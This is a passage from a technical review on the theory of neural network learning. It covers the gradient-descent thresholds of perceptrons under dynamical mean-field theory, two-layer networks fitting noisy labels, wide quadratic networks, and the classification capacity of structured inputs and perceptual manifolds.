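The stability of a pattern is a sum over all the weights with random coefficients, so it obeys the same equation plus the pattern's own push:

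dΔ/dt = −k(t)Δ(t) + ∫ from 0 to t of M(t,s)Δ(s) ds + η(t) + F(t),

where F = max(κ − Δ, 0) and the starting value Δ(0) is a standard normal variable.

This equation makes the theory self-contained. If we knew k, A and M, we could simulate many random paths Δ(t), and averages over these paths would give k, A and M again. The correct functions are the ones this procedure returns unchanged. The equations no longer depend on the number of weights, only on α and κ.

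Two functions then summarize the training run. The correlation C(t,s) is the overlap between the weight vectors at times t and s, so C(t,0) shows how much of the random start survives. The response R(t,s) is the average change in a weight at time t after a unit push at time s. It starts at R(s,s) = 1 and follows

∂R/∂t = −k(t)R(t,s) + ∫ from s to t of M(t,u)R(u,s) du.

In simpler spin-glass models, the noise and memory kernels are explicit functions of C and R, so C and R satisfy a closed set of equations. In the perceptron, computing the kernels requires averaging over whole paths, which makes the equations much harder to solve.

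### Reading the threshold off the equations

For positive margins, the long-time limit can be solved by hand on the side where no solutions exist. Assume that the network eventually forgets its start, and let χ be the integral of the response over time, which is the total effect of a constant push. A weight at rest then equals χη. Its mean square must be 1, so α⟨F²⟩ = 1/χ². A pattern's final stability is z + χF, where z is a standard normal variable. If z is below κ, solving for the shortfall gives F = (κ − z)/(1 + χ). Substituting this into the condition on ⟨F²⟩ gives

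√(α/α_c(κ)) = 1 + 1/χ,

where α_c(κ) is Gardner's capacity. As the load falls to α_c, χ becomes infinite and all the shortfalls vanish. Dynamical mean-field theory therefore gives the same threshold for gradient descent as Gardner's volume gives for the existence of solutions. Manacorda and Zamponi (2022), in *Gradient descent dynamics and the jamming transition in infinite dimensions*, report this calculation and show that it contradicts itself for negative margins. There, the assumption that the network forgets its start is wrong.

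Below the threshold, Manacorda and Zamponi describe the late stages of training with one number, c, the number of patterns at the margin per weight. The noise dies out because no shortfalls remain. The response levels off at 1 − c instead of decaying to zero, because the patterns at the margin constrain only a fraction c of the directions in weight space, and a push along any other direction moves the weights permanently. The memory kernel decays like exp(−(1 − √c)²τ), where τ is the elapsed time. At c = 1 it decays more slowly, as τ^(−3/2).

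For negative margins, the threshold is the load at which c reaches 1. The long-time equations do not determine c, because they require only that every final stability meet the margin, which is true of every solution. Which solution gradient descent reaches depends on its entire path, so finding c requires solving the dynamical equations from the random start until training ends.

At very low loads the kernels vanish, so each violated pattern moves to the margin without affecting the others. Then c equals αΦ(κ), where Φ(κ) is again the share of the sphere that one pattern excludes. Extending this formula to c = 1 would put the threshold at 1/Φ(κ), but in experiments descent succeeds at considerably higher loads.

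At higher loads, Manacorda and Zamponi tried two numerical methods on the closely related equations for soft spheres in infinitely many dimensions. One method guesses the kernels for the whole run and improves them repeatedly, and the other extends the paths one time step at a time. Both were reliable only up to times of about 10 or less, in units where an isolated overlap shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time. Much longer times matter near the threshold, where the memory kernel has a decay time of about 380 at c = 0.9. The methods fail because the forces settle to constant values. Noise values at successive late times are then almost identical, so the correlation matrix used to generate them becomes nearly singular.

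### A point among random obstacles

Manacorda and Zamponi therefore estimated the threshold by simulating a simpler system that obeys the same equations in infinitely many dimensions. A point starts at the origin among randomly placed spherical obstacles and follows gradient descent on an energy equal to half the sum of its squared overlaps with them. They ran the simulation in 2 to 22 dimensions. At low density the point escapes every obstacle and its energy decays exponentially, whereas at high density it slows down as a power law and comes to rest still overlapping some obstacles.

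Density here means the average number of obstacles covering the starting point, divided by the dimension. Extrapolating to infinitely many dimensions, Manacorda and Zamponi put the threshold at 2.1 ± 0.2. Calculations that avoid solving the dynamics do not reproduce this value. The highest density at which zero-energy states exist grows without limit as the dimension increases, so descent fails far below it. A replica estimate of the density where descent should fail gives 3.13, and adding more steps of replica symmetry breaking raises it to 3.43, farther from the simulations.

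In the perceptron, the corresponding density is αΦ(κ), the number of patterns per weight that a random start violates. The two problems should coincide for very negative margins, because each obstacle is then a small cap and descent moves the weights only a short distance over a nearly flat part of the sphere. This suggests that gradient descent has a threshold of α ≈ 2.1/Φ(κ), roughly twice the load at which the convex algorithm of Montanari and colleagues stops working. The ratio of the capacity to the descent threshold would then also keep growing as κ becomes more negative.

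### Experiments below capacity

Annesi and colleagues compared gradient descent with the capacities they had calculated. They trained on a smooth loss,

(1/γ) ln(1 + exp(−γ(Δ − κ))),

summed over the patterns, where the constant γ sets how sharply the loss bends near the margin. They used a step size of 1 and computed each gradient from all the patterns. A run succeeded if every pattern met the margin before the step limit. For the perceptron, they let the length of w vary and rescaled it only when counting errors. For the committee machine, a tree with 100 ReLU units, they rescaled the weights after every step. In each case they chose the variant that succeeded more often.

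| Network | Weights N | Step limit | Loads plotted | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, κ = −0.5 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 million | 4.5 to 4.75 | about 4.7 |
| Perceptron, κ = −1.5 | 100 to 400 | 2 million | 28 to 36 | just over 36 |
| ReLU tree, κ = 0 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 100,000 | 1.6 to 2.65 | 2.65 |

In all three cases, the success rate drops within the plotted range, at loads below capacity, and the drop becomes steeper as N grows. Based on these ranges, gradient descent falls short of capacity by at most about 4% for the perceptron at κ = −0.5, a little over 20% at κ = −1.5, and 40% for the ReLU tree. Annesi and colleagues do not extrapolate the curves to infinite N, so they give no value for the threshold.

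They conclude that gradient descent fails to reach capacity whether or not the typical overlaps have a gap. At κ = −0.5, incremental message passing should reach capacity, so any shortfall there is due to gradient descent itself.

### Size, time and loss

At κ = −0.5 the shortfall is small enough that finite size and limited training time could explain much of it. By Cover's formula, the transition for a perceptron with κ = 0 extends about 2% of the capacity to either side at N = 1,000, and 1% at N = 4,000. The limit of 2 million steps adds a similar error. If the time constant is about (1 − c)^(−3.41) steps, that limit is enough only while 1 − c is above about 0.014. In the obstacle simulations, c grew roughly in proportion to the density, so this corresponds to 1% to 2% of the load. The estimate is rough because it assumes a prefactor of one and takes the exponent from a different loss.

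These effects are less likely to explain the results at κ = −1.5 if the drop lies well below 36, but those networks had at most 400 weights, and Cover's formula gives a spread of 4% to 7% for such sizes. Each hidden unit in the committee machine had only 10 to 40 inputs, while the calculated capacity assumes many more inputs per unit than units. Annesi and colleagues used one step limit per network. Running the same networks with several limits would show whether the drop moves toward capacity as training gets longer.

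The loss may also contribute. The smooth loss still penalizes patterns that already meet the margin, and its minimum can leave a few patterns unsatisfied in exchange for a lower loss on many others. The squared shortfall avoids this because it is zero exactly when every pattern is satisfied. The experiments therefore do not measure the threshold described by the dynamical equations, which assume squared shortfalls and gradient flow on the sphere.

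Practitioners usually compute each gradient from a small random batch of patterns, which adds noise to the descent. *Recent Applications of Dynamical Mean-Field Methods* (2023) reviews studies in which this noise acts like a temperature that falls to zero as training finds a solution. The noise could carry training past some local minima, but the experiments with full gradients do not test this.

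### Are the solutions atypical?

Annesi and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is biased toward highly atypical solutions and fails when it can no longer reach them. The idea comes from work on networks with binary weights, where successful algorithms find rare, dense clusters of solutions.

With continuous weights, descent on the squared shortfalls finds atypical solutions. It leaves a positive fraction of patterns exactly at the margin, while a solution drawn at random has none there. This also happens at positive margins, where descent reaches capacity, so ending at an atypical solution cannot by itself explain why descent falls short of capacity in other cases.

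A stronger version of the idea would identify a class of solutions that descent tends to find and show that this class disappears at the observed threshold. For continuous weights, the widest dense clusters do not fit this description, because they are predicted to break up at too low a load. Annesi and colleagues report only how often descent succeeds, not how the solutions it finds differ from typical ones. Measuring the stabilities of those solutions, or the number of other solutions around them, would test the idea directly. The local minima described by Folena and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, although nobody has calculated the load at which they begin to trap descent from a random start.

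### What has been proved about the dynamics

Mathematicians have proved that the dynamical equations hold for a fixed number of training steps. Han and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, describe every step of gradient descent in multi-layer networks when the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension and the width stays fixed. In this limit, the first-layer weights follow Gaussian distributions that can be computed recursively, and the weights in deeper layers approach definite values. The inputs need not be Gaussian. The labels come from a rule plus noise and the loss is the squared error, so the theorem does not directly cover classifying random labels.

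Panahi (2026), in *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning*, proves the mean-field limit in a new way. The data come from a Gaussian mixture, and the labels carry no information about the inputs if every component has mean zero and the same covariance. Panahi writes the whole training run as a single equation in which the data matrix appears linearly, so the run is the point where a random Gaussian function equals zero. Panahi then extends Gordon's comparison theorem, which concerns maxima and minima of Gaussian functions, to such zeros. If two Gaussian functions have matching covariances, including those with their derivatives, their zeros have the same distribution.

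This allows Panahi to replace the data matrix with independent Gaussian vectors, as Stojnic did to derive Gardner's formula. At any finite size, a slightly perturbed version of the training run has exactly the same distribution as the simpler process. As the network grows, the perturbation vanishes and the simpler process converges to the one described by the mean-field equations. Unlike earlier uses of Gordon's theorem in this field, the argument works without a convex loss, but it requires a fixed number of steps, updates that change by at most a constant multiple of any change in their inputs, and averages that concentrate around their means.

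The theorem assumes a fixed number of steps, so it cannot locate the gradient-descent threshold, near which the required number of steps grows without limit. Panahi notes that the mean-field description may fail when the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of examples. At κ = −0.5, the longest runs of Annesi and colleagues took more than 100 steps per example.

Panahi also proposes corrections for finite networks, which could help separate a true threshold from the effects of network size. The corrections assume, without proof, that setting a real parameter of the theorem to the square root of −1 removes the perturbation. With 2,000 patterns and 2,000 weights, the corrected theory closely matched the fluctuations across 100,000 training runs of a neuron with a smoothed ReLU activation. It was inaccurate for the exact ReLU, perhaps because the kink prevents the theorem from extending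 to imaginary values of the parameter.

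## Training a two-layer network on pure noise

For the perceptron, dynamical mean-field theory defines the gradient-descent threshold exactly, but its equations are too hard to solve over the long training times that matter near the threshold. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) avoided this difficulty for a two-layer network by simplifying the randomness of the data. They found that whether gradient descent can fit random labels depends on both the load and the size of the second-layer weights.

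### The model

The network has d inputs and m hidden neurons, and its output is

f(x) = (1/m) × [a_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x)].

The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and each label is a real number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Each first-layer weight vector w_j has length 1, the second-layer weights a_j can take any value, and the activation function σ has mean zero over a standard normal input. Every hidden neuron receives every input, as in a fully connected committee machine, but the network outputs the weighted sum itself instead of its sign. Training lowers half the mean squared difference between outputs and labels.

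A unit vector with d entries has d − 1 free coordinates, so the network has m(d − 1) + m = md adjustable weights. The load for n patterns is α = n/(md). Fitting the labels exactly means solving n equations in md unknowns, which is generally impossible when α > 1, as in linear regression. Montanari and Urbani let n and d grow together at a fixed width m, and then let m grow at a fixed load. For the same d, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons therefore has to fit ten times as many patterns as one with 100.

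The first-layer vectors start in random directions, and the second-layer weights all start at the same value. The neurons therefore remain statistically interchangeable during training, so a single number a(t) describes the whole second layer.

### Replacing each error by a Gaussian process

Because the pattern is random, the error y − f(x) on one pattern is a random function of the weights. Montanari and Urbani replace it with a Gaussian process that has the same mean and covariance. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. For two weight settings (a, w) and (a′, w′), the outputs have the covariance

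(1/m²) × sum over all i and j of a_i a′_j h(w_i·w′_j),

where h(q) is the covariance of σ at two standard normal inputs with correlation q. This is the kernel that describes the activation function in the theory of wide committee machines. If h(q) = 0.3q + q²/2, for example, each pattern becomes a random polynomial of degree two in the first-layer weights, and training tries to solve n such polynomial equations.

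The replacement makes the dynamical equations much easier to solve. With Gaussian errors, the noise and the memory kernel can be computed directly from the correlation and response functions, so a computer can advance the solution one time step at a time without averaging over random paths.

Montanari and Urbani first checked the equations against gradient descent on the Gaussian model, averaging 10,000 runs with 4 hidden neurons, 100 inputs and 150 patterns. They then trained two-layer networks, whose errors are not Gaussian, on noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The theory matched both the growth of the second-layer weights and the fall of the training error, even though the networks were trained on small random batches and the theory assumes gradient flow. This supports the Gaussian approximation for the activation function they tried, but the thresholds of the two models could still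 differ slightly.

### Why fitting noise takes large weights

Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 that the size of a network's second-layer weights limits how well it can fit noise. If the network fits every label exactly, the average of y f(x) over the patterns equals the average of y², which is about τ². This average is also the sum, over hidden neurons, of each neuron's second-layer weight times the average of y times its output. So for at least one neuron, the average of y times its output must have absolute value at least about τ² divided by the sum of the absolute second-layer weights.

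A single neuron has only d weights, which limits that correlation. For a linear neuron, the best direction for w is along the sum of the vectors y x, and the average of y(w·x) is then about τ√(d/n). For other activation functions, the limit is Lτ√(d/n), where the constant L depends only on σ. With all second-layer weights equal to a, an exact fit therefore requires aLτ√(d/n) ≥ τ², which gives

a ≥ (τ/L) √(n/d) = (τ/L) √(αm).

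At a fixed load, a network that is 100 times wider needs second-layer weights 10 times larger. It is therefore natural to measure the weights by the scale γ = a/√m, which must be at least τ√α/L. Bartlett's bound is only a necessary condition, so gradient flow may need a larger γ.

### The threshold weight scale

Suppose first that training changes only the first layer, while the second-layer weights stay fixed at γ√m. For loads below 1, the dynamical equations then have a sharp threshold, γ_GF(α, m). Above it, gradient flow brings the training error to zero with probability approaching 1 in large systems. Below it, the error settles at a positive value e*(γ). As the width grows, the threshold approaches a limit γ*_GF(α), which rises with the load. The threshold is proportional to τ, because scaling the labels and the second-layer weights by the same factor changes only the units.

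To find the limit, Montanari and Urbani fix γ, solve the infinite-width equations numerically at several loads, and record when the error first falls below 10⁻⁷τ². This time grows without bound as the load α approaches a critical value α*, which they estimate by fitting c(α* − α)^(−ν) to the recorded times. The exponent ν is close to 2 in every case they tried. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore makes training about four times longer, compared with about ten times in the scaling argument for the negative perceptron. Based on results for related spin glasses, they expect that longer training would not move the threshold, even if the time grew like a power of n.

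### Comparing the threshold with existence

Montanari and Urbani calculate where gradient flow succeeds, not where solutions exist. For their Gaussian model, Gordon's comparison theorem supplies a limit on existence. Let G be one random draw of the network's output as a function of its weights. In large systems, almost certainly no weights fit the data if n exceeds the maximum, over all allowed weights, of

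G² / (variance of the output + τ²).

The variance here is over random draws with the weights held fixed. Consider the kernel h(q) = 0.3q + q²/2, with τ = 1 and every second-layer weight fixed at 1. If ρ is the squared length of the average first-layer vector, the ratio is at most

d × [1 − ρ + √(ρ² + 0.3ρ)]² / (1 + 0.3ρ + ρ²/2).

The best value of ρ is about 0.11, where the ratio is 1.17d. No network of this kind, however wide, can fit more than 1.17d noise labels.

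For the same kernel, noise and weights, Montanari and Urbani estimate that gradient flow in very wide networks succeeds up to about 1.18 patterns per input. They got this value both by extrapolating from finite widths and by numerically solving the infinite-width equations. It exceeds the existence limit by about 1%, which must be numerical error, so in this example gradient flow fits about as many patterns as any method could.

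The same bound applies to second-layer weights of size γ√m. For wide networks whose kernel has the nonlinear part q²/2, it becomes

γ ≥ τ √(α/(1 − α/2)),

or 0.59τ at a load of 0.3. It is slightly stronger than the condition from the correlation of single neurons, which gives 0.55τ.

### When the second layer also learns

In ordinary training the second-layer weights also change, and a network that starts below the threshold can grow past it. How training proceeds depends on whether these weights start large, at γ₀√m, or small, at a value a₀ that does not depend on the width. In the table, time is scaled so that the speed of the weights is n/d times the gradient of the loss.

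| Start | Time | Second-layer weights | First-layer vectors | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1/m | Almost constant | Shift slightly, until they sum to about zero | Falls to ½[τ² + γ₀²(h(1) − h′(0))] |
| Large | 1 | Almost constant | Turn by large angles | Falls to zero if γ₀ is above the threshold, otherwise to e*(γ₀) |
| Large, γ₀ below threshold | m | γ grows to the threshold | Keep adjusting to γ | Falls from e*(γ₀) to zero |
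| Small | 1 | Almost constant | Shift slightly | Stays near τ²/2 |
| Small | √m | Grow, but stay far below √m | Turn by large angles | Stays near τ²/2 |
| Small | m | Reach order √m; γ grows to about the threshold | Keep adjusting to γ | Falls to zero |

With a large initialization, training first removes the part of the network's random initial output that is linear in the inputs, because this is the quickest way to lower the error. Small shifts of the first-layer vectors are enough to remove it, because it vanishes once the vectors sum to zero, as they do in typical solutions of the fully connected committee machine. With γ₀ = 1, τ = 1 and h(q) = 0.3q + q²/2, this stage lowers the error from 0.90 to 0.75, which is still worse than the 0.50 of a network that always outputs zero. The network starts to fit the individual labels only in the next stage, when the first-layer vectors turn by large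 angles.

With a small start, the output is tiny compared with the labels, so the errors are almost equal to the labels themselves. Each neuron turns toward directions in which its output correlates with the noise. In doing so it climbs a random function on the sphere, and the neurons influence one another only through their shared a(t). After a change of time variable, the equations are exactly those for gradient descent in the spherical p-spin model, a standard model of a spin glass. If the nonlinear part of the kernel is c²q^k, the climb ends at a height of

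E = 2c √((k − 1)/k)

in units of √d. For k = 2 this is the highest point of the random function, but for k = 3 the highest point is about 1.5% higher, so gradient descent gets stuck slightly below it.

Once the neurons have reached this height, their steady correlation with the noise makes the second-layer weights grow at a constant rate,

a(t) ≈ τ√α E t/√m.

With h(q) = 0.9q + q³/6, τ = 0.6 and a load of 0.3, E is 2/3 and γ grows by about 0.22 every m units of time, so the weights need a time of order m to reach the scale √m that Bartlett's bound requires.

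From either start, γ changes so slowly in the last stage that the first layer has time to settle at each value of γ. The training error therefore follows the curve e*(γ), which Montanari and Urbani had calculated with fixed second-layer weights. When γ reaches γ*_GF, the error and the gradient are both zero, so γ stops growing. Training ends near the smallest weight scale at which gradient flow can fit the labels, unless γ₀ was already larger. Numerical solutions at increasing widths, and simulations of actual networks, approach the curve. It is an open problem whether the last stage follows the curve exactly in the limit of infinite width.

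Montanari and Urbani prove part of this account for the original network, without the Gaussian approximation. They show that if σ has bounded slope, no second-layer weight can exceed a₀ + a₁t at time t, where a₁ does not depend on the width. Together with Bartlett's bound, this implies that a network with a small initialization needs a time of at least order √m to fit the noise. The dynamical theory predicts a longer time, of order m.

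### A hidden rule plus noise

Suppose now that each label is φ(u·x) plus noise, where φ is a fixed function and u an unknown direction. With a large start, the network quickly learns the best linear approximation to the rule. The first-layer vectors then turn only in directions perpendicular to u, so the network treats the nonlinear remainder of the rule as additional noise. The threshold becomes

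γ*_GF(α, φ, τ) = √(τ² + ‖φ‖² − φ̂′(0)²/h′(0)) × γ*_GF(α),

where ‖φ‖² is the mean square of φ for a standard normal input, φ̂(v) is the covariance between the rule and a neuron whose vector has overlap v with u, and γ*_GF(α) is the threshold for pure noise with τ = 1. The term with φ̂′(0) is the part of the signal that a linear function captures.

For example, let φ be the same function as σ, with h(q) = 0.9q + q²/2 and τ = 0.3. The rule has a mean square of 1.4, and the linear part contributes 0.9 of this. The remaining 0.5 and the noise variance of 0.09 act like noise with a standard deviation of √0.59 ≈ 0.77, so the threshold is 2.6 times higher than for the true noise alone. At a load of 0.3, gradient flow fits these labels from γ₀ = 1, so the threshold for pure noise at this load is at most τ/0.77 ≈ 1.30τ. The existence bound implies that it is at least 0.59τ.

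The test error, the same squared loss on new patterns, does not improve while the network fits the noise. In this example, with the large start, the test error is ½(0.59 + 0.5γ₀²), or 0.545 for γ₀ = 1, once the network has learned the linear part. It stays there while the training error falls to zero. The lowest possible test error is τ²/2 = 0.045, and always predicting zero would give 0.745. If γ₀ starts below the threshold, the test error rises in the last stage, because the growing γ adds more of the network's random output to each prediction.

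A small start gives much better predictions, but only temporarily. When φ is again equal to σ, the first-layer vectors align with u in a time of order 1, and the training and test errors fall together to nearly τ²/2. After a time of order m, the second-layer weights have grown to order √m, and the overlap v between the first-layer vectors and u falls to about 1/a. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The component of degree k in the rule enters the output with a strength of about a v^k, so when v is close to 1/a, the linear component remains while all higher ones vanish as the network widens. The training error goes to zero, and the test error rises, ending close to its value for a large start at the threshold. Simulations of actual networks with 200 inputs show the same rise in test error.

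The best time to stop is therefore before the second-layer weights grow, and this window lengthens in proportion to the width. *A scenario for learning in overparametrized neural networks* (2025), a summary from Urbani's institute, IPhT, uses the separation to explain why very large networks work. However, the comparison between widths holds the load fixed, so a wider network also has more data. It does not show that widening a network on a fixed data set delays overfitting by the same amount.

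### Random equations

A network with a single hidden neuron and a fixed second-layer weight is a simpler case. The covariance of its outputs at weight vectors w and w′ is a²h(w·w′), which depends only on their overlap w·w′. Several groups have studied systems of n random equations of this type in their own right. In 2023, Kamali and Urbani applied the procedure of fitting diverging training times to a simpler model of this kind.

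Once the first-layer vectors sum to zero, the nonlinear parts of different neurons contribute almost independently to the output. At times of order 1, the wide network follows the same dynamical equations as a single neuron with second-layer weight γ, α patterns per input, and an activation function without its linear part. The threshold γ*_GF(α) is therefore the weight at which gradient flow can solve a system of random equations with α equations per unknown.

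If the random equations are linear, the threshold has an explicit formula. Let N unknowns form a vector of length γ, and let the n = αN equations have standard normal coefficients and noise of standard deviation τ on the right-hand side. The shortest exact solution has a length of τ√(α/(1 − α)). Longer solutions also exist, because adding a vector that the equations ignore changes the length without changing the fit. Exact solutions of length γ therefore exist whenever γ is at least

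τ √(α/(1 − α)),

which is 0.65τ at a load of 0.3, τ at 0.5 and 3τ at 0.9. The required length becomes infinite at a load of 1, where there are as many equations as unknowns. In nonlinear systems, gradient flow may stop at a higher value of γ than the one at which solutions first exist.

### Nearly linear training

If γ is large, turning the first-layer vectors slightly can change the output enough to fit the labels. The network is then approximately linear in the changes of its weights. This is called lazy training, and neural tangent kernel theory describes it. Fitting the labels then means solving n linear equations in md unknowns, which is possible up to a load of 1.

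How much the vectors must turn depends on γ. Suppose one subtracts the network's initial output, so that training starts from zero. In the Gaussian model, the shortest solution of the linear equations turns each vector by a typical angle, in radians, of

(τ/γ) √(α/(1 − α)) / √(h′(1) − h′(0)).

For h(q) = 0.3q + q²/2, the last factor is 1. Keeping the turns to 0.1 radians requires γ = 6.5τ at a load of 0.3 and γ = 30τ at a load of 0.9. At a load of 0.3, nonlinear training can fit noise with a γ of at most 1.30τ, so lazy training needs much larger weights than are necessary to fit the labels. The linear approximation fails at any fixed γ close to one pattern per weight.

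Without the subtraction, increasing γ is not enough to make training lazy, because training must also cancel the network's initial output, which grows in proportion to γ. For the same kernel and a load of 0.3, the linear estimate of the angle approaches 0.46 radians as γ grows. This is why Montanari and Urbani find large rotations in the first layer even for initializations they call lazy.

### Wide quadratic networks

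The theory so far assumes far fewer hidden neurons than inputs. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) let the width grow in proportion to the number of inputs d, and the number of patterns in proportion to d². Their activation function is quadratic and all second-layer weights are equal and positive, so the output is a linear function of the d × d matrix Z = WWᵀ. The columns of W are the first-layer weight vectors, which can have any length. Z is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues.

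Rotating the hidden neurons among themselves leaves Z unchanged, so many settings of the md weights give the same function, and md overstates the number of free parameters. Z has only d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and its rank is at most m.

Martin and colleagues study labels generated by another quadratic network, possibly with noise, and add a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss. Like Montanari and Urbani, they replace the data with a Gaussian version, and numerical experiments support the replacement. Their equations for long training times give a critical width smaller than d. Gradient flow brings networks above this width to the lowest loss that any positive semidefinite matrix can achieve, while narrower networks end at a higher loss that depends on their width.

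As the penalty goes to zero, these equations also give an interpolation threshold, the number of patterns beyond which the network can no longer fit noisy labels exactly. When the labels contain noise, the test error follows a double descent, rising around this threshold and falling again as the number of patterns grows. The noise-free problem has a separate threshold, above which the network recovers the hidden rule perfectly.

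In the Gaussian version, a network of width d or more can fit at most about d²/4 patterns whose labels are pure noise. If Z could be any symmetric matrix, it could satisfy about d²/2 random linear equations, one for each free entry. Requiring Z to be positive semidefinite halves this number, because the positive semidefinite matrices form a cone that equals its own dual, and random equations stop having solutions in such a cone when their number reaches half the dimension of the space. At width d, the limit is one pattern for every four weights, even though Z has about one free entry for every two weights.

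## Inputs with structure and labels that are only partly random

Most of the thresholds so far assume that each input is an independent random vector. In real data, neighboring pixels in a photograph are correlated, many photographs show the same object, and labels mostly follow from the inputs. These departures affect the capacity in different ways.

### Real inputs with random labels

Correlations between inputs do not by themselves change the capacity of a single neuron at κ = 0, because Cover's count requires only that the inputs be in general position. If the inputs span only part of the space, for example because some pixels are always black, the number of dimensions they span replaces N.

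Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, asked whether the training loss, like the threshold, carries over to structured inputs. For the squared loss it should, because the outputs that N weights can produce on P patterns form an N-dimensional subspace of a P-dimensional space. Whatever the inputs are, a random vector of labels has on average a fraction N/P of its squared length in that subspace. The lowest loss, half the mean squared error, is therefore ½(1 − 1/α) at loads α above 1. Gerace and colleagues prove this limit for inputs from any mixture of Gaussians.

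For other convex losses, they prove that a mixture of clouds with different centers but the same covariance gives the same loss as a single Gaussian cloud. Moving a cloud's center shifts the outputs of all its patterns together, which helps the patterns labeled +1 and hurts about as many labeled −1. The loss is therefore lowest when the weights are perpendicular to the centers, which rules out only a few of the N directions. The covariance also has no effect on the loss if training doesn't penalize the length of the weights, because shrinking the weights in one direction cancels any stretching of the inputs in that direction.

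With a penalty on the weights, the loss depends on the covariance of the inputs, because the penalty depends on the weights' length. A positive margin also depends on this length, so Gardner's formula for κ > 0 does not apply unchanged to correlated inputs.

The equivalence also fails when the clouds have different covariances. Gerace and colleagues constructed two clouds in 900 dimensions, each of which varied mostly in directions where the other barely varied. Even in this extreme case, with a penalty on the weights, the loss differed only slightly from that of a single cloud with the same overall covariance. On three standard image collections with random labels, the measured losses closely matched the Gaussian predictions. The images had first gone through a fixed transformation that spreads them across all the dimensions and makes the clouds' covariances more alike.

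The proofs cover only convex losses. Finding the smallest fraction of misclassified patterns above capacity is a non-convex problem, so the universality of that fraction is a conjecture. The theory also does not cover networks with trained hidden layers.

### Whole sets of inputs with one label

A classifier should give the same label to a dog seen from any angle. The responses of a group of neurons to all these views form a continuous set of points, which neuroscientists call a perceptual manifold. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extended Gardner's calculation to these manifolds. The load α is now the number of manifolds per weight, and a weight vector solves the problem if every point of every manifold lies on the correct side by at least κ. Each manifold still has one random label.

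Suppose that each set varies in D directions around a center at distance 1 from the origin, and that the centers and directions are random. The outputs for one set then depend on only D + 1 numbers, the components of the weight vector along the center and along the D directions. Clark and Sompolinsky derive the capacity from these components with the argument they used for single points. Before any correction, the components form a vector T of independent standard normal variables. Training moves T to the nearest vector V that satisfies the margin for the whole set, so

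1/α = average of the smallest ‖V − T‖², subject to V·s ≥ κ for every point s of the set.

The correction V − T is parallel to the point s closest to the decision boundary. Chung and colleagues call s the anchor point. For a set of one point, the formula reduces to Gardner's.

If the sets are very large, the weight vector must be perpendicular to all their directions, because otherwise some points would lie on the wrong side. For P sets, this leaves N − PD dimensions in which the weights must separate the P centers. At κ = 0 this is possible up to P = 2(N − PD), so the capacity is 2/(1 + 2D). For sets of any size, the capacity is between this value and 2. With 1,000 weights and D = 10, the neuron can separate about 2,000 tiny sets but only about 95 huge ones.

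The case D = 1, where each set is a line segment, can be worked out in full. Let R be half the length of the segment, measured in units of the distance from the origin to its center. The allowed vectors V form a wedge in the plane, and the average squared distance from a random point T to this wedge gives

1/α = ½ + (2/π) arctan R.

A line separates a whole segment if it separates its two endpoints, so the table also gives the number of endpoints per weight.

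| Half-length R | Segments per weight | Endpoints per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Very large | 0.67 | 1.33 |

At R = 1 the two endpoints are perpendicular, like two unrelated random inputs, and the neuron can separate two endpoints per weight, as Cover's theorem predicts. Shorter segments have similar endpoints, so the shared label makes the task easier. The endpoints of longer segments point in nearly opposite directions but must have the same label, which is harder than fitting random labels. Structure in the data can therefore raise or lower the capacity.

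For balls of radius R in a large number of dimensions D, the point nearest the boundary is typically closer to it than the center is, by about R√D. A small ball therefore acts like a single point with a margin of R√D. With D = 100 and R = 0.1, this margin is 1 and the capacity is about 0.52, Gardner's value for κ = 1. A radius of a tenth of the distance to the center reduces the capacity by almost three quarters. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes the same trade-off, in which the capacity stays constant as long as R√D does.

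Other shapes have about the same capacity as a ball whose radius and dimension come from the statistics of the anchor points. Chung and colleagues also studied unbalanced labels, where a small fraction f of the sets has the rarer label. For single points, the capacity then grows like 1/(f|ln f|). For sets, the imbalance raises the capacity only if fR² is much less than 1. Otherwise the capacity stays near 1/D even when f is tiny.

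Training can change the geometry of these sets. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, treat the last-layer responses to each image class as one set. They project the responses onto random subspaces and find the fewest dimensions in which a linear classifier can still separate randomly labeled classes. The capacity is the number of classes divided by that number of dimensions. In an image classifier trained on ten classes, the capacity rose more when training changed the network's internal features more. The last layer's capacity therefore depends partly on training, not only on the number of weights.

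### Continuous outputs

Many tasks require a number, such as an object's position, instead of one of two labels. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) defines a capacity for this case, where the output for every point of a set must lie within a tolerance ε of the set's target value.

For single random inputs with normally distributed targets, the capacity depends only on the ratio of the tolerance ε to the standard deviation of the targets. At zero tolerance it is 1, the regression threshold. Evaluating their formula gives about 1.17 patterns per weight at a tolerance of half a standard deviation and 1.85 at a full one. At the larger tolerance, weights of zero would already satisfy 68% of the patterns. For spheres, the capacity falls as the radius or the dimension grows. At zero tolerance it is 1/(D + 1), because the weights must satisfy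 one equation for the center of each sphere and one for each of its D directions.

Slatton and colleagues tested the theory on recordings from the visual system of macaque monkeys viewing objects that varied in size, position and background. For each property, such as size, they divided the range into five intervals and grouped the responses to 15 images in each. They then found how many dimensions of a random projection a linear readout needed to succeed at least half the time.

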